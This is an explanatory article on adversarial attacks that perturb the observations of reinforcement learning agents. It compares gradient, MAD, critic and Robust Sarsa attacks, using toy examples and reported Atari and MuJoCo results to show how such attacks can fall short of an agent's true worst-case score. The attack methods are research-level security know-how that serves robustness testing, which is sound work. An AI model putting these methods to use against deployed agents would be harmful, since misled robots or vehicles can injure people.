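# Pessimistic and optimistic assumptions in attacks on reinforcement learning policies, and how close attacks come to the true worst case

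## Background: altering what a reinforcement learning agent observes

Adversarial attacks on observations are small changes to what a trained reinforcement learning agent sees, chosen to make it act badly. They change neither the agent's program nor the rules of its environment. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to demonstrate such attacks against fully trained agents. Changes too slight for a person to notice in video-game images often cut the agents' scores by half or more.

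Developers also commonly use such attacks to test how badly an agent could perform when its sensor readings are misleading, before anyone relies on it to steer a car or an industrial robot. They attack the agent and record its score, but a weak attack can make the agent look more robust than it is. To find the lowest score, an attacker has to judge what each action will lead to while the agent is under attack, and attacks differ in what they assume about this.

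### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for tasks that require a series of decisions. In the simplest version of the loop described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment gives the agent a reward r (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state. The agent picks actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of picking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over an episode, such as one game. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return of an episode is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and R(π) is the average return of policy π.

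A robot vacuum cleaner is in a hallway, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it turns towards the kitchen, it earns 1 for dust on the way and 10 for cleaning the kitchen at the next step, so the return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If it turns towards the stairs, it earns nothing at first and then −20 for the fall, so the return is 0.9 × (−20) = −18. These returns are the Q-values of the two actions. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the average of its Q-values weighted by the probability that the policy picks each action. If the policy picks the kitchen 90% of the time, the value of the hallway is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−18) = 7.2. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so the kitchen has an advantage of 2.8 and the stairs have one of −25.2.

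An action's Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. The value of 10 for turning towards the kitchen is based on a policy that cleans the kitchen on arrival. If the policy instead took the robot through the open garden door and into a pond, for a reward of −30, the Q-value of turning towards the kitchen would be 1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −26, and the stairs would be the less harmful choice. Anyone who ranks actions by Q-value therefore has to decide which policy to assume.

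### The state-adversarial decision process

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of this loop that attackers can target as the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. The usual formal model of attacks on observations comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly inaccurate GPS reading. The route would be safe from the reported position, but the car is actually somewhere else and hits a wall.

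The model is called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s) for each state s, containing all the observations the attacker may show when the true state is s. The attacker is a function h that picks one of them, h(s). At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows h(s) to the victim, which draws an action from π(·|h(s)). The reward and the next state then depend on that action and the true state s. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the same model in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* and note that any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action, because the attack changes neither the rewards nor the dynamics.

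Without some limit on B(s), the problem becomes trivial, since the attacker could show the victim anything. Most work therefore allows every observation within a distance ε of the true one, ‖h(s) − s‖ ≤ ε, and calls ε the perturbation budget. The attacker may use the full budget at each step. The changes a given ε allows depend on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every number in the observation may change by up to ε at the same time. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the length of the whole change. Budgets from different papers therefore often cannot be compared directly.

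Both the victim's network and the attacker's function stay fixed during an episode, so one can treat the pair as a single policy. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

π_h(a|s) = π(a|h(s)).

The right side is the victim policy π acting on an altered observation. The left side is the attacked policy π_h, which acts on the true state in an ordinary environment. π_h has its own return R(π_h) and Q-values Q^(π_h), and standard reinforcement learning theory applies to it unchanged. Choosing how to alter the victim's observations therefore amounts to choosing a policy π_h.

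However, in state s the attacker can only make the victim respond as it already does to some observation in B(s). If the vacuum cleaner turns towards the kitchen at every observation within ε of the hallway, the attacker cannot send it to the stairs from there. The reachable policies are all the attacked policies that an attacker can produce from a given victim within the budget, and a larger ε can only add to them. How much harm they can do depends on the victim, and a policy that performs well without an attack can be easy to harm. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the best policy collects no reward once an attacker makes the first state look like the second, and the other two look like the first. A policy that acts at random does worse than the best policy when there is no attack, but this attack does not reduce its reward.

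For a fixed victim, finding the strongest attacker is itself a decision problem. Zhang and colleagues show that the lowest value an attacker can force in each state satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where s̃ is the observation shown to the victim and p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The formula has the attacker try every permitted observation, work out which actions the victim would then take, and add the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever those actions lead. Starting from any guess for V and applying the formula over and over, one converges on the exact answer. A computer can do this for a small grid of squares. For a game whose observations consist of thousands of pixel values, it cannot run through every state and every permitted alteration, and practical attacks have to approximate.

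### Computing a perturbation

The commonest approximation comes from work on image classifiers. The attacker writes down a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from some chosen answer, and computes its gradient with respect to the observation, ∇ₓL. For each pixel the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

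x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The method moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down, in a single step. They explain that such small changes are enough because they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear function with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes shift the output by ε × m × n. The Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked take in four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so a budget of 0.001 per pixel would shift a linear output by about 28 times the average weight size. Many neural networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the method to work. A policy has no true label to measure the loss against, so Huang and colleagues used the action the victim's policy ranked highest.

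FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point for the entire move. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ))).

The projection Π brings the observation back within the budget whenever a gradient step moves it outside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reaching nearly the same loss every time. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. They tested classifiers, which treat each image as a separate decision. Against an agent, PGD may find close to the highest loss at every time step and still miss the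 lowest return if the loss poorly predicts what happens later.

An attack can be untargeted or targeted, depending on the loss it uses. An untargeted attack pushes the victim away from the action it prefers by increasing the loss for that action. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an action t and decreases its loss, which pushes the victim towards t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adapts FGSM to targeted attacks by swapping in the target label and changing the plus sign to a minus. If the vacuum cleaner could also stand still, an untargeted attack would count as a success once the robot stopped turning towards the kitchen, even if it then stayed safely in the hallway. With a targeted attack, the attacker can choose the stairs. The target may also be a full set of action probabilities for every state. The attacker then needs a second policy to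 supply them, such as the deceptive policy of Qiaoben and colleagues, which they train to collect as little reward as possible.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

To push one set of action probabilities towards or away from another, an attacker needs a measure of the distance between them, and two are common. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no possible actions in common. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution: D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)). It is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit.

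Suppose an altered observation changes the vacuum cleaner's probabilities from 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the stairs to 0.5 for each. The total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, while from the new probabilities to the old it is about 0.51. Total variation distance never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence (here √0.184, or about 0.43), so authors who want a guarantee about total variation distance often work with KL divergence, which is easier to compute.

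Neither number measures harm. In the hallway, this shift lowers the expected return from 7.2 to −4 if the robot behaves normally afterwards. If the two Q-values were 10 and 9.9, the same shift would lower the expected return by 0.04.

### Test beds, victims and what the attacker knows

Most experiments use either Atari games or walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Atari games, the agent sees the last few screen images and chooses from a short list of joystick moves; in Pong, scores range from −21 to 21. The MuJoCo robots include Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The agent receives a list of numbers describing the robot's body (17 for Walker2d, 111 for Ant) and chooses continuous forces for the joints. It earns reward mainly for moving forward, so an attack that makes it walk backwards can make the return negative.

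Qiaoben and colleagues attack agents trained with three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action and takes the action with the highest. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the value of states to help judge the actor's choices. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also learns a policy directly, and clips its training objective to discourage large policy changes in a single update. The difference matters to an attacker because an alteration either changes a DQN's chosen action or leaves it the same. The total variation distance between the DQN's behaviour before and after the alteration is therefore always 0 or 1, and the gradient of its choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by converting the Q-values into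 smooth probabilities when computing the perturbation, without changing the victim itself.

Attacks of this kind assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker sees the true state at every step and has the victim's network, including the weights it needs to compute gradients. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers that lacked the victim's weights and computed gradients on a similar policy instead. These attackers did less damage the less they knew about the victim, but the damage was still significant in most of the games. Qiaoben and colleagues further assume that the attacker has access to the environment or a simulator of it, where it can play for as long as it likes and learn what actions lead to. An outsider would rarely have all of this, but the assumptions are reasonable for a developer testing an agent before release, who usually has the weights and the simulator already.

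Even so, the result of such a test can be hard to interpret. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along the agent's path in reinforcement learning, unlike in classification. An altered observation changes the action, the action changes the next state, and the next state determines what the attacker can do after that. An attack that does well at each separate step may therefore still leave the agent on a path where little can go wrong. Even a large drop in score may not be the worst that could happen. Qiaoben and colleagues ran several attacks on one trained Ant agent, all with the same budget. Its average score was 5,861 without an attack and 413 under one of the stronger attacks, but two other attacks drove it below zero.

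## What worst-case performance means, and why pushing an agent off its best action can miss it

### Two minimums

An agent's worst performance can mean two things. The environment minimum is the lowest return that any policy can get in the environment, which an agent trained to fail might reach. The reachable minimum is the lowest return among the policies reachable at a given budget. It is the victim's true worst-case performance at that budget, because some permitted attack achieves it and none does more harm.

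Suppose a robot goes Left or Right, then chooses an action in the room it enters. In the left room it can play Safe, for a reward of +10, or Jump, for −100. In the right room it can play Safe, for +8, or Trip, for −5. Rewards are not discounted. The victim policy goes Left and plays Safe in either room, so it earns +10 when nobody attacks it. An attacker with a small budget can flip the victim's choice at the start and in the right room, but not in the left room, where the victim plays Safe for every observation the attacker is allowed to show it. An attacker with a large budget can flip all three choices.

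| Behaviour | Return | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then Safe | +10 | reachable | reachable |
| Right, then Safe | +8 | reachable | reachable |
| Right, then Trip | −5 | reachable | reachable |
| Left, then Jump | −100 | out of reach | reachable |

The environment minimum is −100 at any budget, but the reachable minimum is −5 at the small budget and −100 at the large one. Someone who took −100 as the worst case at the small budget would reject a robot even though no attack within that budget can make it jump.

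The environment minimum also cannot help a developer choose between two agents, since it is the same for both. In Pong it is −21 for every agent. It is still useful as a floor, because for any attacker h within the budget

environment minimum ≤ reachable minimum ≤ R(π_h).

The score under an attack therefore can't be lower than the true worst case, except through noise from averaging over a limited number of episodes. If an attack drives the score down to the environment minimum, the score, the true worst case and the minimum are all equal, and no attack can lower the score further. If the score stays above the minimum, the attack may have been weak or the victim may be robust, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

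Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, illustrated the two minimums for an environment with two states and three actions. They sampled 5 million random policies and plotted each as a point, with its value in one state on the horizontal axis and its value in the other on the vertical. The points filled a polygon. They then altered one trained victim's observations at random 100,000 times and plotted the resulting policies the same way. These filled a smaller polygon inside the first. The lower left corner of the large polygon is the environment minimum, and the lower left corner of the small one is the reachable minimum. A different victim or budget would change only the small polygon.

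### Finding the strongest attacker is a reinforcement learning problem

To find the reachable minimum, one can treat the attacker as the agent and the victim as part of the attacker's environment. Zhang and colleagues worked this out in a lemma. The states stay the same. The attacker's action in state s is the observation s̃ that it shows the victim. The next state is s′ with probability

p̂(s′|s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a|s̃) p(s′|s, a),

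which averages over the actions the victim might take on seeing s̃. The attacker's reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed. Any observation outside the permitted set B(s) costs the attacker a penalty larger than anything it could win back later in the episode, so the best attacker never exceeds the budget.

These pieces make up an ordinary Markov decision process. By standard theory, any such process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that needs no randomness and is best from every state. So there is an attacker that is strongest from every state, and it can show the same altered observation each time a given state comes up.

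In the two-room example, we can find the worst case by working backwards. At the small budget, the lowest value the attacker can force is +10 in the left room and −5 in the right room, so at the start it should send the victim Right. At the large budget, the left room's value falls to −100 while the right room's stays at −5. The attacker should now let the victim go Left, as it normally would, and alter only what it sees in the left room. The larger budget changes the attacker's best first move, even though the smaller one was already enough to flip the victim's choice at the start.

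Sun, Zheng and colleagues proved the same existence result in terms of policies. Their attacker's action is a set of action probabilities, and it receives a reward of minus infinity for any set that no permitted observation would produce. They show that the reachable policies always include one with the lowest value in every state (Theorem 19). They add that if an attacker knows this policy, a targeted attack towards it is the strongest attack, but they regard finding the policy as no easier than training a good agent.

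Although one attack is the strongest against a fixed victim in every state, the victim isn't guaranteed a single policy that is the best defence in every state. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, a policy that always takes the first action has a value of 0 in the first state and 100 in the other two under the strongest attack, while a policy that acts at random has a value of 50 in all three. No policy keeps the 100s and also earns something from the first state, so none is the best defence in all three.

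Finding the worst-case attack can still take a great deal of computation. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning (2023)* generalises Zhang and colleagues' construction to other kinds of attack, and notes that an attacker with full knowledge of the environment and the victim can solve the resulting problem in polynomial time with standard planning methods. But the time is polynomial in the size of the attacker's problem, and in a video game that problem is still far too large. Attackers therefore either train a network to choose the observations or replace their real goal with a simpler one that they can compute one observation at a time.

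### Pushing the victim off its preferred action

The simplest replacement is to make the victim's highest-ranked action less likely. Huang and colleagues did this at every step, assuming that a well-trained victim's highest-ranked action is roughly the best one available. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or where any action leads.

In the two-room example, this attack flips the victim's first choice from Left to Right and its second from Safe to Trip, for a return of −5. This is the lowest return an attacker can force at the small budget. At the large budget, the attack causes the same behaviour, although a return of −100 is now possible. Left is the best first move if the victim then plays Safe, but it is also the first step towards the worst outcome. Pushing the victim off its best action therefore steers it away from the room where the attacker could do the most harm.

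Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which targets the whole set of action probabilities rather than only the preferred action. In each state, the attacker looks for the permitted observation s̃ that maximises D_KL(π(·|s)‖π(·|s̃)), the KL divergence between the victim's normal behaviour and its behaviour under attack. For a walking robot whose policy outputs an average force for each joint plus random variation of a fixed size, this means moving the average forces as far as possible from their normal values, where joints with less random variation count for more. At the true observation, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and plain gradient ascent starting there would not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step.

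They derived MAD from a theorem about how much an attack can cost the victim. The largest loss of value in any state is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward) × (largest total variation distance the attacker can cause).

If no permitted observation changes the victim's behaviour much, no attack can do much harm. But the attack maximises the change in behaviour, and a large change can allow a large loss without necessarily causing one. The theorem's bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the values of two policies cannot differ by more than 200, and the bound is below 200 only if the total variation distance stays below about 1%.

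In the two-room example, MAD behaves like the attack of Huang and colleagues. The victim always picks one of two actions, so an attack can only change its behaviour by switching it to the other action, and the return is again −5 at both budgets. If the victim acts partly at random, MAD can even help it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might go to the kitchen with probability 0.6 and fall down the stairs with probability 0.4. An observation that lowers the kitchen's probability to 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.38. An observation that raises it to 0.99 gives 1.18, because falling, which used to be common, becomes very rare. MAD would choose the second observation, which makes the robot safer.

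### How far untargeted attacks fall short

Sun, Zheng and colleagues showed that attacking the preferred action can fail even when the attacker computes every perturbation perfectly. Their Lemma 25 uses an environment much like the two-room example, except that the victim acts partly at random and one of the rooms has a single fixed reward. For illustration, suppose the victim can stop at once for a reward of 0 or enter a room with rewards of +10 and −30, where it takes one of the two. It enters the room with probability 0.8 and, once inside, takes the +10 with probability 0.8. The attacker can shift each of these probabilities by up to 0.2.

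Without an attack, the room's value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so going on is better than stopping. An attack inside the room lowers that value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6, which makes stopping better. An untargeted attacker still makes going on less likely, because it was the better action before the attack. The victim then goes on into the room with probability 0.6, for an expected return of −3.6. An attacker that raised this probability to 1 would lower the victim's expected return to −6.

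The lemma states that in some environments, an attacker that fully minimises the probability of the best action is never a strongest attacker. Lemma 28 proves a weaker result for MAD. In the same environment, raising and lowering a probability by the same amount produce the same total variation distance, so they are equally good solutions under MAD, even if one of them is the strongest attack.

Experiments on trained agents show that untargeted attacks can fall far short of the true worst case. Sun, Zheng and colleagues attacked a DQN agent that averaged 46,278 points in the Atari game RoadRunner, allowing changes of at most 0.0005 to pixel values between 0 and 1. Of the untargeted attacks, Huang and colleagues' lowered the average to 17,012 and MAD lowered it to 36,074. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered it to 0, which is the lowest possible score and therefore the true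 worst case at that budget.

On Walker2d, MAD lowered the agent's score barely more than random noise did. Zhang and colleagues report that one PPO agent scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 with random perturbations and 4,469 under MAD. Another of their attacks, which uses estimated Q-values, reduced the same agent's score to 914 with the same budget. A developer who had tried only MAD would have concluded that the agent was very robust.

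In other cases an untargeted attack is enough to reach the worst case. When Qiaoben and colleagues attacked a DQN agent in Pong, ten PGD steps against its preferred action at each moment gave an average score of −21.0, the lowest possible. Pong probably suits this method because the worst outcome is to miss every ball, and an agent that keeps making wrong moves will do that without being steered into a particular situation. Even in Pong, the method can fall short when the perturbation budget is small. In Sun, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which allowed changes of only 0.0002 per pixel, attacking the preferred action brought a DQN agent down to −10, while their trained attacker reached −21.

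### Attacking only at selected moments

If the trouble is that the attacker interferes when it should not, it could choose its moments. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a strategically-timed attack, mainly to make attacks harder to detect. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is far away costs nothing, whereas the same mistake just before the ball arrives loses the point. An episode of L steps allows 2^L choices of when to attack, too many to compare, so they used a rule of thumb. The attacker computes

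c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s),

the gap between the victim's most and least likely actions, and attacks only if the gap reaches a threshold β. For a DQN, it first converts the Q-values into probabilities. The idea is that an agent has a strong preference when the choice matters. Across five Atari games, this attack did as much damage as attacking at every step while altering only about 25% of the observations on average. It saved effort without finding a lower score.

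In the two-room example, the result depends on the threshold. If the victim is a DQN with accurate Q-values, its values at the start are 10 for Left and 8 for Right, which gives a gap of 0.76. In both rooms the gap is almost 1. With a threshold below 0.76, the attacker interferes everywhere and gets −5 at either budget, as before. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker doesn't interfere at the start, so the victim goes Left. The attacker can then make the victim jump at the large budget, for −100, but not at the small budget, where the victim collects +10. An attacker that tried both thresholds and kept the lower score would find the reachable minimum at both budgets.

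A small change to the example makes the rule fail. Suppose Jump is possible only from a balcony off the left room, and a robot that steps onto the balcony and then plays Safe still earns 9.5. Stepping out now looks like a trivial mistake, with a gap of about 0.24. A threshold low enough to trigger an attack in the left room also triggers one at the start, which sends the victim Right. With a higher threshold, the victim never reaches the balcony. No threshold gives −100, although an attacker with the large budget could get it by flipping the victim's two choices after the start. The rule measures how much the victim would lose from one mistake if it behaved normally afterwards, but here the large loss takes two mistakes in a row.

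Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) similarly objected in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the timing rule considers only the current step. In their critical point attack, the attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then predicts where each possible sequence of wrong actions over the next few steps would lead, and attacks if one of them would take the victim far enough from its normal course. For a simulated racing car, they measured this deviation by the distance from the centre of the road. In one run, the attacker found no worthwhile attack at step 36, but at step 64 it found one that would put the car in serious danger three steps later. Altering a single observation was enough to defeat the driving agent, and altering two was enough in Pong and Breakout.

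The method is limited as a way of finding the worst case because it looks only a few steps ahead and someone has to define what counts as damage for each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using the reward to measure damage, but found that their reward predictions became inaccurate over longer stretches.

### Three classes of attack

Qiaoben and colleagues sorted the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each observation into three classes, each defined as a set of attacker functions h.

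- H₁ contains untargeted attacks at every step, such as the attack of Huang and colleagues and MAD.
- H₂ contains untargeted attacks at selected steps. In each state, the attacker either applies the untargeted algorithm or shows the true observation. The strategically-timed attack belongs here.
- H₃ contains targeted attacks at every step. The attacker has a target policy π′, taken from a set Π_adv of policies available to it, and alters each observation to bring the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of π′.

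Qiaoben and colleagues' sorting of attacks is rough. Lin and colleagues push the victim towards its least likely action, which would usually be called a targeted attack, but Qiaoben and colleagues call it untargeted because that action need not be the worst one. They also put the critical point attack in H₂, although its attacker chooses which wrong actions to cause based on their consequences.

To show the weakness of H₁, they built a small grid world with one square worth +1, another worth −1 and a single gateway square. Both the best and the worst policies move right through the gateway, because both reward squares lie beyond it. An attack from H₁ always makes the move to the right less likely, which keeps the victim from reaching the −1 on some attempts. The gateway has the same role as the start of the two-room example at the large budget, and the argument here also depends on a large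 budget. If the attacker could not turn the victim towards the −1 after the gateway, blocking the victim there could be the most harmful option left.

An attacker from H₂ could leave the victim alone at the gateway, so the second counterexample relies on there being more than two directions. At the critical square, the victim normally moves right, and the untargeted algorithm would make it move in another direction, such as down. The attacker can choose only between these two moves, and the −1 lies in a third direction. If the algorithm pushed the victim towards the −1, one could put the penalty somewhere else. With only two actions per state, the counterexample would not work, because the attacker could make a deterministic victim take either action by flipping its choice or leaving it alone. This is why choosing the right moments to attack was enough in the two-room example.

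Qiaoben and colleagues conclude that the search for the strongest attacker belongs in H₃. Their Theorem 3 states that, with an appropriate budget and set of target policies, H₂ contains every attacked policy that H₁ can produce, and H₃ contains every one that H₂ can produce. H₂ contains H₁ at any budget, since attacking at every step is one way of choosing when to attack. To show that H₃ contains H₂, they remove the limits on both ε and Π_adv. A targeted attacker could then make the victim follow any policy, so H₃ contains every policy. The theorem is true under those conditions, but the budget is meant to rule them out, and the proof doesn't establish whether H₃ still contains H₂ when ε is small.

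At a small ε, whether H₃ still contains the other two classes depends on the available targets. It does if the attacker may choose any policy as its target and computes perturbations perfectly, because it can then target the policy that an untargeted attack produces and reproduce it exactly. But Qiaoben and colleagues define Π_adv as the policies an attacker can obtain without perturbing any observations, for example by training in the environment, and the right target may not be among them. Suppose the only available target in the two-room example is a policy that goes Left and jumps. At the small budget, the targeted attack leaves the victim with +10, while the untargeted attack leaves it with −5.

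A larger class of attacks also doesn't guarantee that a particular attack in it performs well. Qiaoben and colleagues' Ant agent scored 5,861 without an attack, 1,648 under MAD, and 5,071 under a targeted attack that used a critic's value estimates. On Hopper, the score was 1,869 under MAD and 2,808 under the targeted attack that had done so well against Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d agent. Both targeted attacks choose their targets using value estimates for the unattacked victim.

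## The pessimistic assumption: judging actions by the unattacked agent's values

An attacker that chooses targets by their consequences needs a Q-value for every action. The right one is Q^(π_h)(s, a), the expected return if the victim takes action a now and the attack continues afterwards. With these values, the attacker could look in each state s for the observation s̃ that minimises

Σₐ π(a|s̃) Q^(π_h)(s, a).

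But Q^(π_h) depends on what the attacker will show the victim in every later state, and the attacker needs the Q-values to decide that.

The victim's own Q-values, Q^π, are much easier to get. A DQN estimates them every time it picks an action, and anyone with a simulator can estimate them for other agents by letting them play. They give the return if the attacker interferes once and then leaves the victim alone. An attacker that uses them in place of the unknown values acts as if

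Q^(π_h)(s, a) ≈ Q^π(s, a).

Qiaoben and colleagues call this the pessimistic assumption because the attacker is pessimistic about the attack and expects the victim to do about as well as before. Elsewhere in robust reinforcement learning, "pessimistic" describes an agent that plans for the worst, as in the pessimistic Q-learning that Venkatesh and colleagues study.

Qiaoben and colleagues interpret earlier targeted attacks, including the critic attack and Robust Sarsa, as implicitly following this assumption, but the papers that introduced those two attacks don't state it. Taken literally, the assumption also conflicts with any successful attack. In Qiaoben and colleagues' own tests, the critic attack lowered a DQN agent's score in Pong from 20.5 to −19.7, so the Q-values under attack must have been far from the victim's own.

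### The critic attack

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that the attack of Huang and colleagues makes the best action less likely without necessarily making the worst one more likely. They defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value, and assumed that the victim's training had brought its Q-values close to the optimal ones. Against an agent of the DQN type, their attack works as follows in each state s:

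1. Find the action with the lowest Q-value, a_w.
2. Convert the Q-values into probabilities and compute the gradient of −ln π(a_w|s) with respect to the observation. Moving against this gradient makes a_w more likely.
3. Take several steps of random length from s in that direction. Each one gives a candidate observation.
4. For each candidate, work out which action the victim would take on seeing it, and look up that action's Q-value in the true state s. Show the victim the candidate with the lowest value.

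The attack combines two goals. Steps 1 and 2 try to make the worst action as likely as possible, a goal Sun, Zheng and colleagues call MaxWorst. Step 4 searches for the lowest Q-value among the actions the attacker can cause, a goal they call MinQ. For a victim that acts partly at random, MinQ means minimising Σₐ π(a|s̃) Q^π(s, a).

Making the worst action more likely can raise the average Q-value of the victim's actions. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, −19 and −20, and the victim takes each of the first two half the time, for an average of −4.5. An observation that changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0 and 0.2 raises the average to 4, even though the victim now takes the worst action a fifth of the time.

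Pattanaik and colleagues' attack lowered returns more than Huang and colleagues' did on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. A cruder version that replaced the gradient with random noise but kept the final check also lowered returns more than Huang and colleagues' attack. Checking what an action leads to therefore seems to help even without a good search direction, although the random version also had the advantage of several tries per step.

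A walking robot has no list of actions to rank, because it chooses continuous forces. Some algorithms for such tasks, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), train an actor that outputs the forces and a critic that estimates their Q-value. The attacker then follows the critic's gradient downhill. Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the original version, which used the gradient of Q(x, π(x)), with the altered observation x in both places. This gradient leads partly towards observations that depict a bad situation. The robot isn't in that situation, however, and may react to it harmlessly. A vacuum cleaner that sees the edge of the stairs would probably just turn away. The corrected update keeps the true state s in the first place:

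xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · ∇ₓQ(s, π(xₖ))).

It looks for an observation that makes the victim choose a bad action for the state it is really in.

PPO has no such critic, since it learns only the value of states, V. For PPO agents, Zhang and colleagues' critic attack searched for the observation with the lowest V, which repeats the same mistake. The attack lowered their Walker2d agent's score only from 4,620 to 4,589, and their Humanoid agent averaged slightly more under attack (5,495) than without it (5,271). The Ant agent that scored 5,071 under Qiaoben and colleagues' critic attack was also a PPO agent, so its high score may be weak evidence of how attacks with good Q-values perform.

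### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues designed Robust Sarsa so that the attacker would not depend on a critic left over from training. Since the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can run it without attacking it and learn its Q-values from the recorded steps. A standard algorithm for this is Sarsa, named after the state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and next action a′ that it uses from each step. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′). If the vacuum cleaner collects a reward of 1 and the network estimates the value of its next action at 10, then with γ = 0.9 the estimate for the current action moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

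A network can fit the record well and still mislead an attacker. In any given state, the victim tends to choose much the same forces each time, so the data contain little about what slightly different forces would lead to. The network's output may rise and fall steeply there for no real reason, and a gradient attack follows exactly those slopes. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise

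Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum is the ordinary Sarsa error. The second is large when a small change to the action changes the estimated value a lot, and λ sets its weight. "Near" can mean, for example, that each force differs by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. No one can check every nearby action, so Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the second sum and minimise that. They widen the neighbourhood gradually during training, try several values of λ, and keep the network that lowers the victim's score the most. The attack is the corrected critic update with the new network replacing the old critic.

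The slopes that remain after this training are more likely to reflect real differences between actions. On Hopper, the attack lowered a PPO agent's score to 2,757 with plain Sarsa and to 779 with robust Sarsa, which includes the extra term. A DDPG agent balancing a pendulum kept its perfect score of 1,000 under the plain version but fell to 92 under the robust one. The robust version gave the lower score in 19 of Zhang and colleagues' 25 comparisons. One exception was a PPO agent on Humanoid, which scored 716 under the plain version and 1,036 under the robust one.

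The extra term makes the estimate of Q^π more useful, but Robust Sarsa still estimates Q^π, so even a perfect network would rate each action as if the attack ended after this step. Its training data also come from undisturbed play, and an attacked robot can soon end up in postures that the data do not include. Robust Sarsa is still a strong attack. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tried 432 configurations of it on each agent. It gave the lowest score of three attacks in 10 of 18 cases, although the other two train an attacker by reinforcement learning.

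### Where the victim's values mislead the attacker

In the two-room example, the victim's Q-values at the start are 10 for Left and 8 for Right. An attacker that relies on these values sends the victim Right and then makes it trip, for a return of −5. With the large budget, it could have achieved −100 by letting the victim go Left and then making it jump. It avoids Left because the Q-value of 10 assumes that the victim plays Safe afterwards. In the left room, though, this attacker would have made the victim jump, because Jump has by far the lowest Q-value there.

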